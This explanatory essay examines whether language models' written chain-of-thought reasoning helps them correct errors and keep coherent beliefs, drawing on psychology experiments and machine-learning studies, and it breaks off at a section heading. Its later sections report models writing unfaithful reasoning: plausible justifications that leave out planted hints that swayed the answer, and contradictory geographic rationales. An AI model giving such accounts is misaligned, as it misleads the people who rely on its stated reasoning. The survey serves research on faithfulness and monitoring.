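# Does reasoning in writing help language models correct themselves and hold coherent beliefs?

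## Written reasoning, self-correction and coherence explained

Externalized reasoning is reasoning that a person or a language model writes out as text, before or after giving an answer. People use it to find mistakes, since someone who writes out an argument may notice that the last line contradicts the first. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now often write hundreds or thousands of words of reasoning before a short reply. Researchers disagree about what this reasoning does. It might expose conflicts among a model's answers and so help to remove them, or it might mostly justify an answer the model would have given anyway. Part of the disagreement is about words, since "correcting itself" and "being consistent" can each mean several different things.

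### How a model writes

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text, so a reply of five hundred tokens takes five hundred rounds. The model's own earlier words are therefore input to each new step, just as the user's question is. If the model writes a wrong sum in line two and remarks in line five that the sum looks odd, both the error and the remark are input when it writes line ten.

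Writing also gives the model somewhere to keep intermediate results. Nearly all leading models use a design called the transformer, in which each token passes through a fixed stack of layers of computation. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, point out that only the written text can carry information from the later layers back to the earlier ones. Any long enough series of dependent steps therefore has to pass through the text, a limit made precise by theorems on serial computation. *Galactica* (2022), which describes a language model for science, compared this to the scratchpads people use because their working memory is small. It also noted that much of the worked reasoning on the internet, which models learn from, leaves out steps that the writer did mentally.

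A model's chain of thought is the step-by-step text it writes before its final answer. An early form was called a scratchpad. Users could get older models to write a chain of thought by adding a line such as "Let's think step by step" to the question. Reasoning models write a long one without being asked, because their developers have trained them to, usually by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards).

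DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company trained an early reasoning model. The model wrote 16 attempts at each question, and each attempt was scored on whether the final answer was right and whether the text followed the required layout. Training then made the attempts that scored above their group's average more likely. Nobody graded the reasoning itself. Accuracy on AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, the texts grew longer, and at one point the word "wait" suddenly became much more common. In a printed example, the model stops partway through an equation with nested square roots, writes that this is an "aha moment" and starts again. It begins the new attempt by squaring both sides, just as it began the first, so the tone of a text is a poor guide to whether the reasoning has changed.

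Chains of thought now vary widely in length. On one set of probability questions, *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) reports about 400 reasoning tokens per answer from GPT-6.1 Sol and 16,900 from DeepSeek V4-Pro, which ran at a higher effort setting.

### Reflection and self-correction

Reflection is text in which a model reviews a candidate answer it has already reached. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) counted reflections in *First Try Matters* by having a second language model mark every line in a chain of thought where an answer to the question appears. The text between one marked answer and the next is a reflection. A reflection is confirmatory if it ends in the same answer it started from, whether that answer is right or wrong, and corrective if it replaces a wrong answer with the right one. It can also replace a right answer with a wrong one, or one wrong answer with another.

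Self-correction is a model improving its own earlier answer or step, not merely changing it. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 criticize and then revise its answers to a set of hard multiple-choice reasoning questions. Revision turned 12.75% of all its answers from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong, so accuracy fell from 35% to 34.5%.

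The example shows intrinsic self-correction, in which the model has only the question, its first answer and an instruction to look again. With outside feedback, it also receives information such as an error message from a program it wrote, a search result, a person's comment or the news that its answer was wrong. Stav and colleagues regard the intrinsic case as the more direct test of whether a model can recognize its own mistakes. A model that repairs a program after a failed test has shown that it can use the test result, but it might never have found the fault alone. Experimenters can give outside feedback by accident, for example by asking for a second try only when the first was wrong. Critics have attributed some of the gains in earlier work to help from known correct answers.

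### What counts as a model's belief

As a working definition, a model's beliefs are what its answers and choices consistently imply it takes to be true, or how likely it takes a claim to be. This definition makes no claim about inner experience. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) adopts a similar definition from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in which a model believes something if, when asked directly, it consistently says so or says things that fit with it. *Are language models rational?* (2024) uses a stricter definition, in which not every internal state that represents the world is a belief, because beliefs have their own standard of correctness, which is truth.

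Beliefs also vary in strength. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* calls these strengths degrees of belief, or credences, and experimenters usually write them as probabilities between 0 and 1.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether the behavioral sense of belief is useful for language models. They gave each model 16 different requests about the same case, such as a patient's risk of kidney disease or whether a player in the party game Werewolf is the werewolf. Some requests asked for a probability and others for a decision. They then fitted a single number per case to represent the degree of belief, and checked whether the number inferred from some answers predicted the others. For highly capable models, it ranked the unseen answers correctly in roughly 80 to 95% of comparisons. It did much worse for weak models.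 In the best models, one plain request for a probability provided over 90% of the predictive value of the whole set, which gives some support to the many experiments that only ask for a probability. Smolin and Wilder allow that a skeptic could accept all these results and still deny that this is belief, but predictable behavior is enough for studying revision and consistency.

Other researchers infer a model's belief from its reasoning text. In *Martingale Score*, He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) have a second model judge how strongly the text favors a claim at its beginning and at its end. They want to detect belief entrenchment, a systematic tendency for reasoning to push a belief further in the direction it already leaned. A single move from 0.7 to 0.8 doesn't prove entrenchment, since the reasoning may have turned up good grounds for it. But if high starting beliefs tend to rise and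 low ones tend to fall over many questions, the starting belief predicts the change, and a rational reasoner who could foresee that change would already have made it.

### Accuracy, coherence, faithfulness and stability

Suppose someone gives a probability of 0.7 to the claim that a new bridge will open this year, and 0.4 to the claim that it will not. Exactly one of these claims will turn out true, so the probabilities should sum to 1. They sum to 1.1, so the person must change at least one of them to be coherent.

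Beliefs are coherent if they agree with one another by the rules of logic or probability, whether or not they are true. It is incoherent to believe that the bridge has a 70% chance of opening and a 40% chance of not opening. A person with these beliefs should be willing to pay 70 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the bridge opens, and 40 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it does not. They would spend $1.10 on the two tickets and collect $1.00 whatever happens.

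The rule doesn't determine which number to change, though. The pair 0.6 and 0.4 would satisfy it, and so would 0.7 and 0.3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) places the fault in the combination of beliefs. Its example is Ravi, who believes that all taxes are illegitimate and that income taxes are legitimate. A left-liberal and an anarcho-capitalist will disagree about which belief Ravi has good reason to hold, but they can agree that the two are inconsistent. Each belief may even be acceptable by itself. If the evidence permits either 0.6 or 0.61 for a claim, then 0.61 for the claim and 0.4 for its negation are each acceptable, but they add up to more than 1.

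Coherence does improve accuracy a little. Forecasts can be scored by adding up the squared distance of each number from the truth, which is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one, so a lower total is better. The pair 0.7 and 0.4 scores 0.25 if the bridge opens and 0.85 if it does not. Subtracting 0.05 from each makes the pair coherent and lowers the scores to 0.245 and 0.845. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) cites the general theorem: for any incoherent set of forecasts, some coherent set scores better whatever happens. The guaranteed gain is tiny compared with the effect of whether the bridge actually opens. Moving to 0.7 and 0.3 instead would score 0.18 if it opens and 0.98 if it does not.

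Answers are accurate when they match the world, and perfectly coherent answers can still be inaccurate. Someone who gives a probability of 0.95 that the bridge will open and 0.05 that it will not is coherent, but badly wrong if it doesn't open. Coherence and accuracy are still connected, because when two answers conflict, at least one must be wrong. Potash found that larger conflicts went with larger errors in all seven models he tested. Close agreement between answers is therefore a good sign, but it does not guarantee that they are accurate.

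Good calibration doesn't guarantee coherence either. A forecaster is calibrated if the things it rates 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. This is an average over many cases, usually with only one way of asking. Li and colleagues asked the model Qwen3.8-27B, with its written reasoning switched off, to state probabilities for 480 statements and their negations. Each pair should sum to 1, but the sums were off by 0.122 on average, a little more than in the bridge example. The measurement method mattered, since the average error was 0.293 when they took the probabilities from the model's first output token instead of asking the model to state them.

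A model is stable if it gives the same answer when a question is repeated, even in different words. A model that gives the same contradictory probabilities every time is stable but incoherent. To separate instability from incoherence, Potash asked models for a probability directly and, separately, for the probabilities needed to calculate it, using three wordings. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had gaps of the same average size between the direct and calculated figures, equivalent to six or seven percentage points for a probability near 50%. GLM's gaps mostly scattered around zero as the wording changed, so averaging several answers would shrink them. Gemini's gaps stayed away from zero on particular questions, so asking again would repeat the same contradiction.

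Rewording a question can also push answers consistently in one direction. A framing effect is a change in choice caused by describing the same options in different words. Smolin and Wilder presented one decision as a rule to act above a probability of one third, as a choice in which a missed case costs twice as much as a false alarm, and as a bet that wins two points or loses one. The three versions are equivalent for anyone who maximizes expected value. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to act when the decision was presented as a bet, but this difference had largely disappeared in the strongest models.

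Faithfulness is the degree to which written reasoning reflects what actually produced the answer. A person could write a page of sensible remarks about construction schedules when their forecast of 0.7 came from liking the mayor. That reasoning would be unfaithful even if it were coherent and the forecast proved accurate. Researchers can't directly observe what produced a model's answer, so they test for faithfulness indirectly, for instance by planting a hint in the question and checking whether the reasoning mentions it.

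### Inside one text and across conversations

A model can contradict itself within a single text or across separate conversations. Within a text, both statements are part of the input to every later token. If a chain of thought gives a value as 0.7 near the top and the same value as 0.4 further down, the model and any reader have the information they need to notice the contradiction. Separate conversations share only the model's weights, the numbers set by training, unless the developer has added a memory that carries text between them. Without such a memory, neither conversation contains the other's answer, so rereading one of them won't reveal the conflict.

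In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River, in India, lies south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. The model answered no in 198 of 200 tries, and the reasoning printed in the paper compares hemispheres. They also asked whether the salt flat lies south of the river, which it does. The model answered no in 126 of 200 tries, and the reasoning in one of those responses was that "south of" has little meaning for places on different continents. A reader who saw only one of these arguments might accept it.

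Researchers test for inconsistency within a single text by comparing its earlier and later passages. To test for it across separate conversations, they have to put logically related questions in separate calls, as Potash did, so that the model can't see one answer while giving another. Agreement within one text is also easier to produce. A model that has just written 0.7 as the probability of a claim can get the matching 0.3 for its negation by subtraction, but may still give 0.4 when asked only about the negation in a new conversation.

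Smolin and Wilder had two models write five different pieces of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability several times after each piece. About half of the variation in the answers came from which piece of reasoning preceded the question. A belief in the working sense therefore depends partly on the model's weights and partly on the text in front of it, and a revision may change only the text.

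### Three views and five questions

One view is that writing helps a model find and fix inconsistencies, because later steps can use the claims and intermediate steps already written down. A rival view is that written reasoning mainly justifies what the model already believes, and that the answer is largely settled before the reasons appear. A third view is that revision works only when the model can see both conflicting statements and has a way to check which is wrong.

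They disagree on five questions:

1. Do models find and fix errors when someone asks them to review their answers?
2. Does training on long written reasoning produce real self-correction, or better first answers that the rest of the text confirms?
3. Does written reasoning make a model's beliefs agree when it states them in separate conversations?
4. Does it move beliefs toward the evidence, or further the way they already leaned?
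5. Does a revision last beyond the text in which the model made it?

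## The view that writing exposes and repairs inconsistency

People who hold this view often start from their own experience of writing. In an essay on putting ideas into words, the programmer and essayist Paul Graham (2022) argues that writing about a subject usually shows writers that they knew it less well than they thought. Their first words are wrong, their ideas have holes, and half of what ends up in an essay may occur to them while they write it. He thinks the real test is to reread the draft as a neutral stranger who knows only what is on the page, and ask whether it seems correct and complete. Graham says he often spends two weeks on an essay and rereads drafts 50 times.

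Rereading can catch a contradiction because the earlier text is still there to check. Someone who works through a problem in their head may use a word in one sense at the start and another by the end, having forgotten the first. If they write it down, they can see both uses. Graham adds that talking is an easier test than writing, since tone of voice can fill in what the words leave out. He claims that nobody has fully formed ideas about a complicated subject without writing, but not that writing makes ideas right. He draws on his own experience and offers no measurements.

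There is also reason to expect contradictions to survive until something brings the conflicting beliefs together. A set of 100 claims has 2^100 possible combinations of true and false, and in the worst case, checking whether all the claims can be true together means going through every one. Johnson-Laird and colleagues (2004) point out in *How We Detect Logical Inconsistencies* that this would take more than 40 quadrillion years at a million combinations a second. They suggest that people cope by keeping their beliefs in separate sets. If so, a person can hold two conflicting beliefs for years without thinking of both at once, and may first consider them together when writing an essay that needs both. People who do notice a conflict tend to give up at least one of the claims. According to Walsh and Johnson-Laird (2009), in *Changing your mind*, they resolve it by explaining how it arose,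 even when a smaller change to their beliefs would have removed it.

### Experiments on learning

*The Effects of Writing on Learning in Science, Social Studies, and Mathematics* (Graham, Kiuhara and MacKay, 2020) combined 56 experiments with pupils in grades 1 to 12. Some pupils wrote about the material as part of their lessons, while the comparison groups wrote less or not at all. Writing improved learning by 0.30 standard deviations. If test scores follow a bell curve, that would move a pupil from the middle of the comparison group to about its 62nd percentile. The gain was similar in all three subjects and at all school levels.

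The estimate may be somewhat high. Clearing House Unterricht's *Learning through Writing* (2023) breaks it down into an effect of 0.21 in experiments that assigned pupils at random and 0.42 in those that did not. The effect was 0.40 with prompts to think about one's own understanding, the kind of writing closest to what Paul Graham describes, and 0.15 without them. However, the meta-analysis found that no feature of the writing activities reliably changed the result, so that difference could be due to chance.

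Self-explanation is a narrower exercise in which a learner who is reading a text or solving a problem stops to explain, for instance, why a step follows from the one before. In a 2018 meta-analysis of experiments that prompted people to do this, Kiran Bisra and colleagues found an average gain of 0.55 standard deviations. The Psychologist reported that learners usually wrote their explanations, but spoke them in a few experiments. One proposed reason for the gain is that learners who explain notice what they don't know and revise ideas that conflict with what they knew before.

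The type of explanation mattered. Clearing House Unterricht's *Self-explanation as a learning strategy* (2023) lists an effect of 0.87 for prompts to conceptualize the material, 0.68 for prompts to explain it and 0.42 for prompts to justify an answer or step. Prompts to monitor one's own thinking had an effect of 0.19, but only three studies used them.

Both meta-analyses measured learning, usually with a test on the material, but not whether the learners' beliefs were consistent with one another. A pupil can learn new facts about photosynthesis and still hold two contradictory beliefs about plants. The results make it plausible that writing repairs inconsistency, but don't show that it does.

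### The Socratic effect

Much older experiments do measure consistency. In 1960 the psychologist William McGuire proposed that people's beliefs conflict partly because people never think about them together. He predicted that asking people about several logically related beliefs in one sitting would make them notice the conflicts and change their minds to remove them. He called this the Socratic effect, after Socrates, who used questions to lead people to see contradictions.

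Wyer and Albarracin (2005), in *Belief formation, organization, and change*, describe how later researchers measured it. Take two claims: A, that heavy trucks destroy highway paving, and C, that the weight limit for trucks will come down. C could be true because of A or for some other reason. A coherent person's belief in C must therefore satisfy

P(C) = P(A) × P(C if A) + P(not A) × P(C if not A).

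The experimenter asks for each belief on a scale from 0 to 10 and divides by 10. Suppose someone gives 0.8 for A, 0.7 for C if A is true, and 0.2 for C if A is false. The formula gives 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.60. If the person rates C itself at 0.40, their beliefs are inconsistent by 0.20. They could repair this by raising C to 0.60, or by lowering A to 0.4, which reduces the formula's result to 0.40. The measure counts both repairs as equally good, regardless of whether A or C is actually true.

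In 1972 Rosen and Wyer asked people for beliefs of this kind in two sessions a week apart. The beliefs fitted the formula better in the second session. People apparently revised their beliefs after stating them, without any new information about the claims.

Henninger and Wyer found in 1976 that consistency improved between sessions only if people had rated the conclusion, C, before the premises. Those who rated the premises first were already consistent in the first session and did not improve. Wyer and Albarracin suggest that people find it easier to fit a conclusion to premises than the reverse. If so, people who had just rated the premises could adjust C immediately, while those who had already rated C could show the change only when they rated it again. The order effect is also evidence against the explanation that people simply answer more carefully the second time, since extra care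 should help with either order.

The effect may not be universal, since Norenzayan and Kim (2000) found it among Western participants but not among Asian ones. Participants only rated claims on a questionnaire, so the experiments support the part of the view that says stating related beliefs close together leads people to reconcile them, but provide little evidence about long written arguments. Wyer and Albarracin also suggest that beliefs made more coherent this way may resist later persuasion, which would be useful only if the beliefs were true.

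### Why written steps add computing power

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers compares chain of thought to thinking out loud, in which the steps a person speaks feed back into their reasoning. There is a mathematical argument that this feedback lets a language model do computations it could not otherwise do.

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can perform only a fixed number of operations in sequence before it produces a token. A longer input adds parallel operations but no sequential ones, so if a task needs more sequential steps than the layers provide, the model has to write out intermediate results and continue from them.

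Suppose five cups stand in a row in the order ABCDE, and someone swaps the cups in positions 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, then 1 and 5. Writing the row after each swap gives BACDE, then BCADE, then ECADB. Each new line needs only the line above it and one instruction, so the three-hundredth swap is no harder than the third. The order of the swaps matters, since making the same three in reverse gives CEBDA.

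Without writing, the model has to combine all the swaps inside its layers. One shortcut is to merge neighboring swaps into pairs, then the pairs into fours, and so on, which takes about nine rounds for 300 swaps. But longer lists need more rounds, and the model has a fixed number of layers. Some similar-looking tasks can be done in parallel. A person might keep a running tally to find out whether the number of swaps was odd or even, but a transformer can count them all at once, so the theorems don't show that it needs the tally.

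*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how the range of problems a transformer can solve grows with the number of steps it writes.

| Written steps for an input of n tokens | Steps if n is 1,000 | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems that suit highly parallel computation, such as counting |
| About log n | About 10 | Slightly more at most, and still not whether a route exists through a network of one-way streets |
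| About n | About 1,000 | Anything a finite-state machine can do, including tracking the cups |
| Any polynomial in n, such as n² | 1,000,000 for n² | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

A finite-state machine has a fixed number of states and updates its state after each symbol it reads. The five cups have 120 possible orders, so a machine with 120 states can track their order. For the more powerful cases, Merrill and Sabharwal showed how a transformer can use each written token to carry out one step of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer.

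*Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) proves a similar result for two school-like tasks, evaluating arithmetic expressions and solving systems of linear equations. To keep the numbers small, both tasks use arithmetic that wraps around at a prime number, as a clock wraps around at 12. A transformer with a fixed number of layers can't solve problems of every length without writing out the steps, unless its size grows faster than any polynomial in the length, but a transformer of constant size can solve them all if it writes out the steps. Five layers are enough for the arithmetic. Feng and colleagues say this increases the model's "effective depth", since each written step sends the results through the layers again.

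The proofs of limits on answering directly assume that two classes of problems, TC⁰ and NC¹, are different, as is widely believed. Merrill and Sabharwal's constructions also use an idealized form of attention, the operation by which a transformer reads earlier positions. And a proof that some set of weights can solve a problem doesn't show that training will find those weights. When Feng and colleagues trained models on their tasks, those that had to answer directly mostly stayed below 60% accuracy, while those trained on worked solutions learned to solve the problems and did well on longer ones.

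He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, measured the limit directly with a version of the cups puzzle that has 60 possible states. They trained small transformers to give the running result with no written steps, showing them the correct result at every position during training. Two-layer models could follow about the first 8 moves, four-layer models about 30, and eight-layer models about 110. Models that wrote down the result after every move were right every time on lists of up to 128 moves. Models that wrote down only some of the results did no better than guessing.

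### Whether the words matter or only the extra tokens

A skeptic can accept that longer outputs help but doubt that their content matters. Each extra token gives the model another position at which to compute, regardless of which token it is. On this account, the useful computation could happen separately from the reasoning written in the chain of thought.

*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) showed that small transformers can use meaningless tokens to solve problems they otherwise fail. The researchers trained models to decide whether any three items in a list add up to zero. Each item is a short row of digits, which are added position by position, and only the last digit of each sum counts. For example, (1,0), (7,3) and (2,7) pass the test because both sums are 10. Models that had to answer immediately failed on the harder versions, but accuracy reached 100% when the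 researchers inserted a row of dots before the answer. The dots carry no information, but the model can use each dot's position to add one pair of items, with all pairs added in parallel, and then look for a third item that brings the total to zero.

The models learned to use the dots only after training on worked solutions that split the problem into independent pieces. Training on ordinary chains of thought, in which later steps depend on earlier results, didn't work. Commercial models of the time, including Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, did no better with filler on common tests of mathematics and question answering.

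Later models do gain from filler, without any such training. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026) gave open-weight models short systems of equations, such as ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, and asked for a value like 3da − 79 (here, 164). Filler between the question and the answer raised the accuracy of DeepSeek V3 from 31% to 61%, and that of Kimi K2 from 18% to 36%. Dots, ordered numbers and ordered letters worked about equally well. Brauer and colleagues also found intermediate values, such as 81 for da, in the model's internal state at the filler positions. When they copied that state from one question into another, the model's answer to the second question shifted toward the answer to the first, so the model was using what it had stored there.

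So a gain from longer output is not by itself evidence that the written reasoning helped. But filler helps with only some problems. Pfau and colleagues had already pointed out that a row of dots makes a computation wider without making it deeper. The dots are the same whatever the model has worked out, so writing them can't carry a result from the last layer back to the first. Brauer and colleagues' measurements fit this. With filler, the intermediate values formed in order from earlier layers to later ones, as they did when the model answered at once, but they were spread over more positions. When the model wrote out its steps, each value formed just before the place where the model wrote it.

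He, Fan and colleagues proved a general version of the point. If filler replaces a model's chain of thought, the model can do no better than the best shallow computation, meaning one whose number of successive steps stays fixed as the input grows. On their 60-state puzzle, that is no better than guessing once the list is long enough, under the usual assumption about complexity classes. The small transformers were always right when they wrote out their own steps, but when filler or random tokens replaced those steps, they were right between 1.5% and 1.9% of the time, about the same as guessing (1.7%).

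Large models show the same drop, although the reason is less clear. He, Fan and colleagues described the puzzle to Qwen3-32B as a series of rotations of an object. With written reasoning, the model found the final position 62% of the time after four rotations and 29% after eight. When filler replaced its reasoning, it never exceeded 3%. But it did equally badly without its reasoning on two similar puzzles that a shallow computation can solve. The result therefore shows that the model relied on its text, but not that the puzzle's depth forced it to. The 29% also shows that having room to write each step doesn't ensure that the model gets the steps right.

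On ordinary mathematics problems, erasing the chain of thought lowered the accuracy of four open reasoning models by 52 to 60 percentage points on the MATH-500 test, and that of Qwen3-32B by 82 points on the 2024 AIME competition. Some of that loss is unsurprising, because a finished chain usually states the answer, which is erased too. With only the first half of each AIME chain kept, the model was right 33% of the time, and the answer already appeared in that half 38% of the time. Shuffling the sentences barely changed accuracy. The experiments therefore show that the model works out most of its answers while writing, but not which sentences it needed or whether rechecking its work corrected any mistakes. The theorems require only that the text's content depend on the computation so far, not that the text be readable or faithful.

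### What a written derivation lets a model check

The extra computing power matters for inconsistency because checking a derivation can be much easier than producing it. Suppose a model tracking the cups writes BACDE and then, after the swap of the second and third cups, BCDAE. Finding the mistake requires only those two lines and the swap instruction, however long the rest of the text is. Every other line can be checked in the same way at the same time, and He, Fan and colleagues note that a single pass is enough for this kind of check. A model that could never have tracked 300 swaps in one pass could in principle verify all 300 written lines in one, a role similar to that of Paul Graham's stranger. Methods such as Self-Refine and Reflexion, which have a model criticize and redo its own work, depend on a similar assumption that reviewing is easier than getting it right the first time.

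The advantage disappears if the text skips steps. If a model writes only the starting order and the order after 300 swaps, checking the second order means redoing all the swaps.

Beliefs about the world rarely follow from one another as strictly as those in the cups example, but some come close. A model that writes down its four probabilities about trucks and weight limits can calculate 0.60 for the conclusion and see that this doesn't match the 0.40 it gave. But if it favors 0.40, it can make its beliefs consistent by cutting its probability for the claim about truck damage to roads from 0.8 to 0.4.

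## The view that written reasoning mainly justifies what is already held

According to a rival view, most written reasoning defends an answer that came first, from a quick judgment that the person or model can't describe. For example, someone might lower their estimate of truck damage to keep a conclusion about weight limits. Their beliefs would then be coherent, but they would have learned nothing about trucks. People who hold this view can accept that the reasons may be true and that reasoning sometimes changes an answer. But they think a different answer would usually have come with reasons that looked just as good, so readers learn little from the reasons about where the answer came from or whether it is right.

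### Reasoning as a way to persuade

Psychologists have long found that people fail at simple logic problems and look mainly for support for what they already think. These findings are strange if reasoning exists to improve a person's own beliefs. Mercier and Sperber (2011), in *Why do humans reason?*, argue that its main function is to produce and judge arguments in conversation. People depend heavily on what others tell them, and some of it is false, so they check whether a new claim fits what they already believe. A speaker can persuade a listener to accept a claim they would otherwise doubt by showing that it follows from things they already accept. The listener benefits too, because they can judge the argument without trusting the speaker.

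A speaker who wants to persuade has little use for arguments against their own claim. The theory therefore predicts that people will be one-sided when they produce arguments, but fairer when they judge other people's arguments to learn something. In a group that disagrees, one-sidedness can be efficient, since each member gathers the arguments for one option and the others test them. A person who writes alone still gathers arguments for one side, but has nobody to test them.

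A card puzzle devised by the psychologist Peter Wason illustrates how reasons can follow a choice. Participants see four cards showing E, K, 4 and 7, and are given the rule that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. They must say which cards they would turn over to test the rule. The right answer is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, while nothing behind the 4 could. People tend to pick E and 4, the cards that the rule mentions. If the rule instead says that a card with a vowel does *not* have an even number on the other side, they still pick E and 4, which is now correct. Their choice seems to depend on which cards the wording brings to mind. Mercier and Sperber cite evidence that people then use reasoning to justify their choice rather than to check it.

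Other psychologists blame limited working memory, since looking for a counterexample takes effort. Mercier and Sperber reply that people find counterexamples well enough when they want to. In one version of the puzzle, the rule stated a stereotype about a group. When the stereotype was negative, members of that group had a reason to want the rule to be false, and they gave the right answer more than half the time, although the puzzle was no easier for them. Participants in every other condition did so less than 20% of the time.

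Some of the evidence comes from experiments in 1985 and 1991, in which participants wrote a short essay about something they already had an attitude toward. Their attitudes became more extreme, and the change correlated with the direction and number of the arguments in the essay. The theory implies that writers are bad at judging their own claims as a neutral stranger would, which makes it hard to follow Paul Graham's advice to reread a draft that way.

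In 1980, Koriat and colleagues asked people general-knowledge questions, such as whether the Sabines belonged to ancient India or ancient Rome. Participants who had to give reasons for their answer were just as overconfident as those who gave no reasons. Mercier and Sperber infer that the request added nothing because people look for supporting reasons anyway. Participants who had to give reasons *against* their answer became much less overconfident. The experiment supports the theory's account of what people do unprompted, but it also shows that being told to argue the other side can make reasoning useful to someone working alone.

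The theory is hard to test directly because it concerns why an ability evolved, although the case against solitary writing depends only on the bias existing, not on its origin. Mercier and Sperber also concede that other researchers had trouble repeating some of the experiments they discuss, including several in which people supposedly decided better after a distraction than after careful thought. Mere thinking hardened attitudes only among people who knew something about the subject, and the effect shrank greatly when the thing they were judging was in front of them.

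### Reasons for choices people never made

Someone can argue one-sidedly and still know why they hold their opinion. In an experiment published in 2005, the cognitive scientists Petter Johansson and Lars Hall and their colleagues tested whether people know the reasons for their choices. Participants saw pairs of photographs of faces and pointed to the face they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked for their reasons. On some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph.

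Participants missed most of the swaps and explained a choice they had not made. Johansson and Hall call this choice blindness. Some participants cited a feature, such as earrings, that only the face they were handed had, so it can't have led them to choose the other face. These explanations were about as detailed, emotional and confident as the ones people gave for their real choices, so a listener could not have picked out the invented ones by these qualities.

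Hall, Johansson and a colleague later studied moral questions, where people have more at stake than in a choice between two strangers' faces. They used a trick questionnaire that reversed some of the participants' answers. Many participants accepted the reversed answers, and some argued for the opposite of what they had marked minutes earlier.

These experiments show that people can give sincere, fluent reasons that had no part in their choice, but they don't show how often people do this when nobody is deceiving them. The participants also had good grounds to trust the photograph or questionnaire as a record of their choice, and once they accepted it, they explained the choice it showed.

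### Explaining how a policy works

A series of experiments on political opinions seemed to show that reasoning can do more than justify what people already believe. People commonly overestimate how well they understand everyday things such as toilets and combination locks, an error psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. They discover the error when they try to explain how these things work. In *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues (2013) predicted that the illusion also sustains strong political views, and that people who tried to explain a policy would become more moderate.

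In their first experiment, 198 Americans rated their understanding of six policies, such as a national flat tax or a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions. They then explained, step by step, how two of the policies work. Afterward, their average rating fell from 3.82 to 3.45 on a seven-point scale. The 87 who also gave their positions before and after explaining moved closer to neutral, from an average of 1.41 to 1.28 on a scale from 0 (neutral) to 3 (strongest support or opposition).

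In the second experiment, some participants explained how a policy works, while others listed reasons for their position. Explaining made people more moderate, but listing reasons had no overall effect on how extreme their positions were. In the third experiment, participants could donate a 20-cent bonus to a group that campaigned on the issue. Among those who started with the strongest positions, people who explained the policy donated less often than people who listed reasons. Fernbach and colleagues suggested that explaining a policy forces people to confront what they don't know, whereas people can draw reasons from values, hearsay and general principles.

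This is weak evidence that the right kind of writing leads to revision, because the change in positions was small and the second experiment had only 112 usable participants. Crawford and Ruscio (2021), in *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*, used larger samples and preregistered plans to repeat the second experiment twice, with 306 and 405 people, and the third once, with 343. Participants again said they understood the policies less after trying to explain them, but their positions were no more moderate, and they favored their own political side as much as before. None of the key effects reached statistical significance. The familiar finding that people strengthen their beliefs by justifying them did replicate.

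In 2023, Walker and colleagues ran a larger study that covered different time periods and used longer exercises. They found that people held *more* extreme positions when they set out their understanding of a policy. FORRT's *Political Extremism is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, an entry in a database of replications, lists both follow-ups as failures to reproduce the 2013 result.

The experiments measured both whether people noticed a gap in their understanding and whether they revised their position, and people often did the first without the second. This isn't necessarily irrational. Someone may support a single-payer health system because they think everyone should have medical care, and discovering that they can't explain its financing doesn't weaken that reason. A more moderate position isn't necessarily more accurate either. But for writing to correct beliefs, the writer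 has to recognize that a belief depends on what they can't explain, and then change that belief. A language model can fail in a similar way by writing that a step looks doubtful and then giving the answer it already had. Some confirmatory reflections may be failures of this kind.

### Planting a hint

Experimenters can show that a person's stated reason is false by secretly swapping the photograph, and they can test a language model's stated reasons in a similar way by planting a hint, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is C. They ask the same question with and without the hint. If the model switches to C when the hint is there, the hint evidently influenced the answer. The experimenters then check whether the written reasoning mentions it.

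Miles Turpin and colleagues made this test well known in 2023. In one version, they gave models example questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models became more likely to answer A to the next question, and wrote plausible arguments for it without mentioning the pattern. The models they tested are now long out of date and were not trained to reason at length.

Results for newer models depend on whether the experimenters read the chain of thought or the shorter reply that follows it. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, cites 2026 tests of twelve reasoning models by Kaan Yüksel and colleagues. An acknowledgment of the influential hint appeared 87.5% of the time in the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the time in the replies. A user who reads only the reply therefore sees something much closer to a justification than a researcher who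 reads the whole chain does.

The 87.5% figure is a problem for a sweeping version of the view, since it means the chain usually did mention something that had influenced the answer. But a planted hint is easy to report because it is a visible piece of text that either changed the answer or did not. What a model learned in training is not visible in this way, and several influences may combine in different strengths. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash usually answered no to both questions about the Ajay River and the salt flat, but its reasoning cited geography and did not mention that tendency.

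### Cutting and corrupting the reasoning

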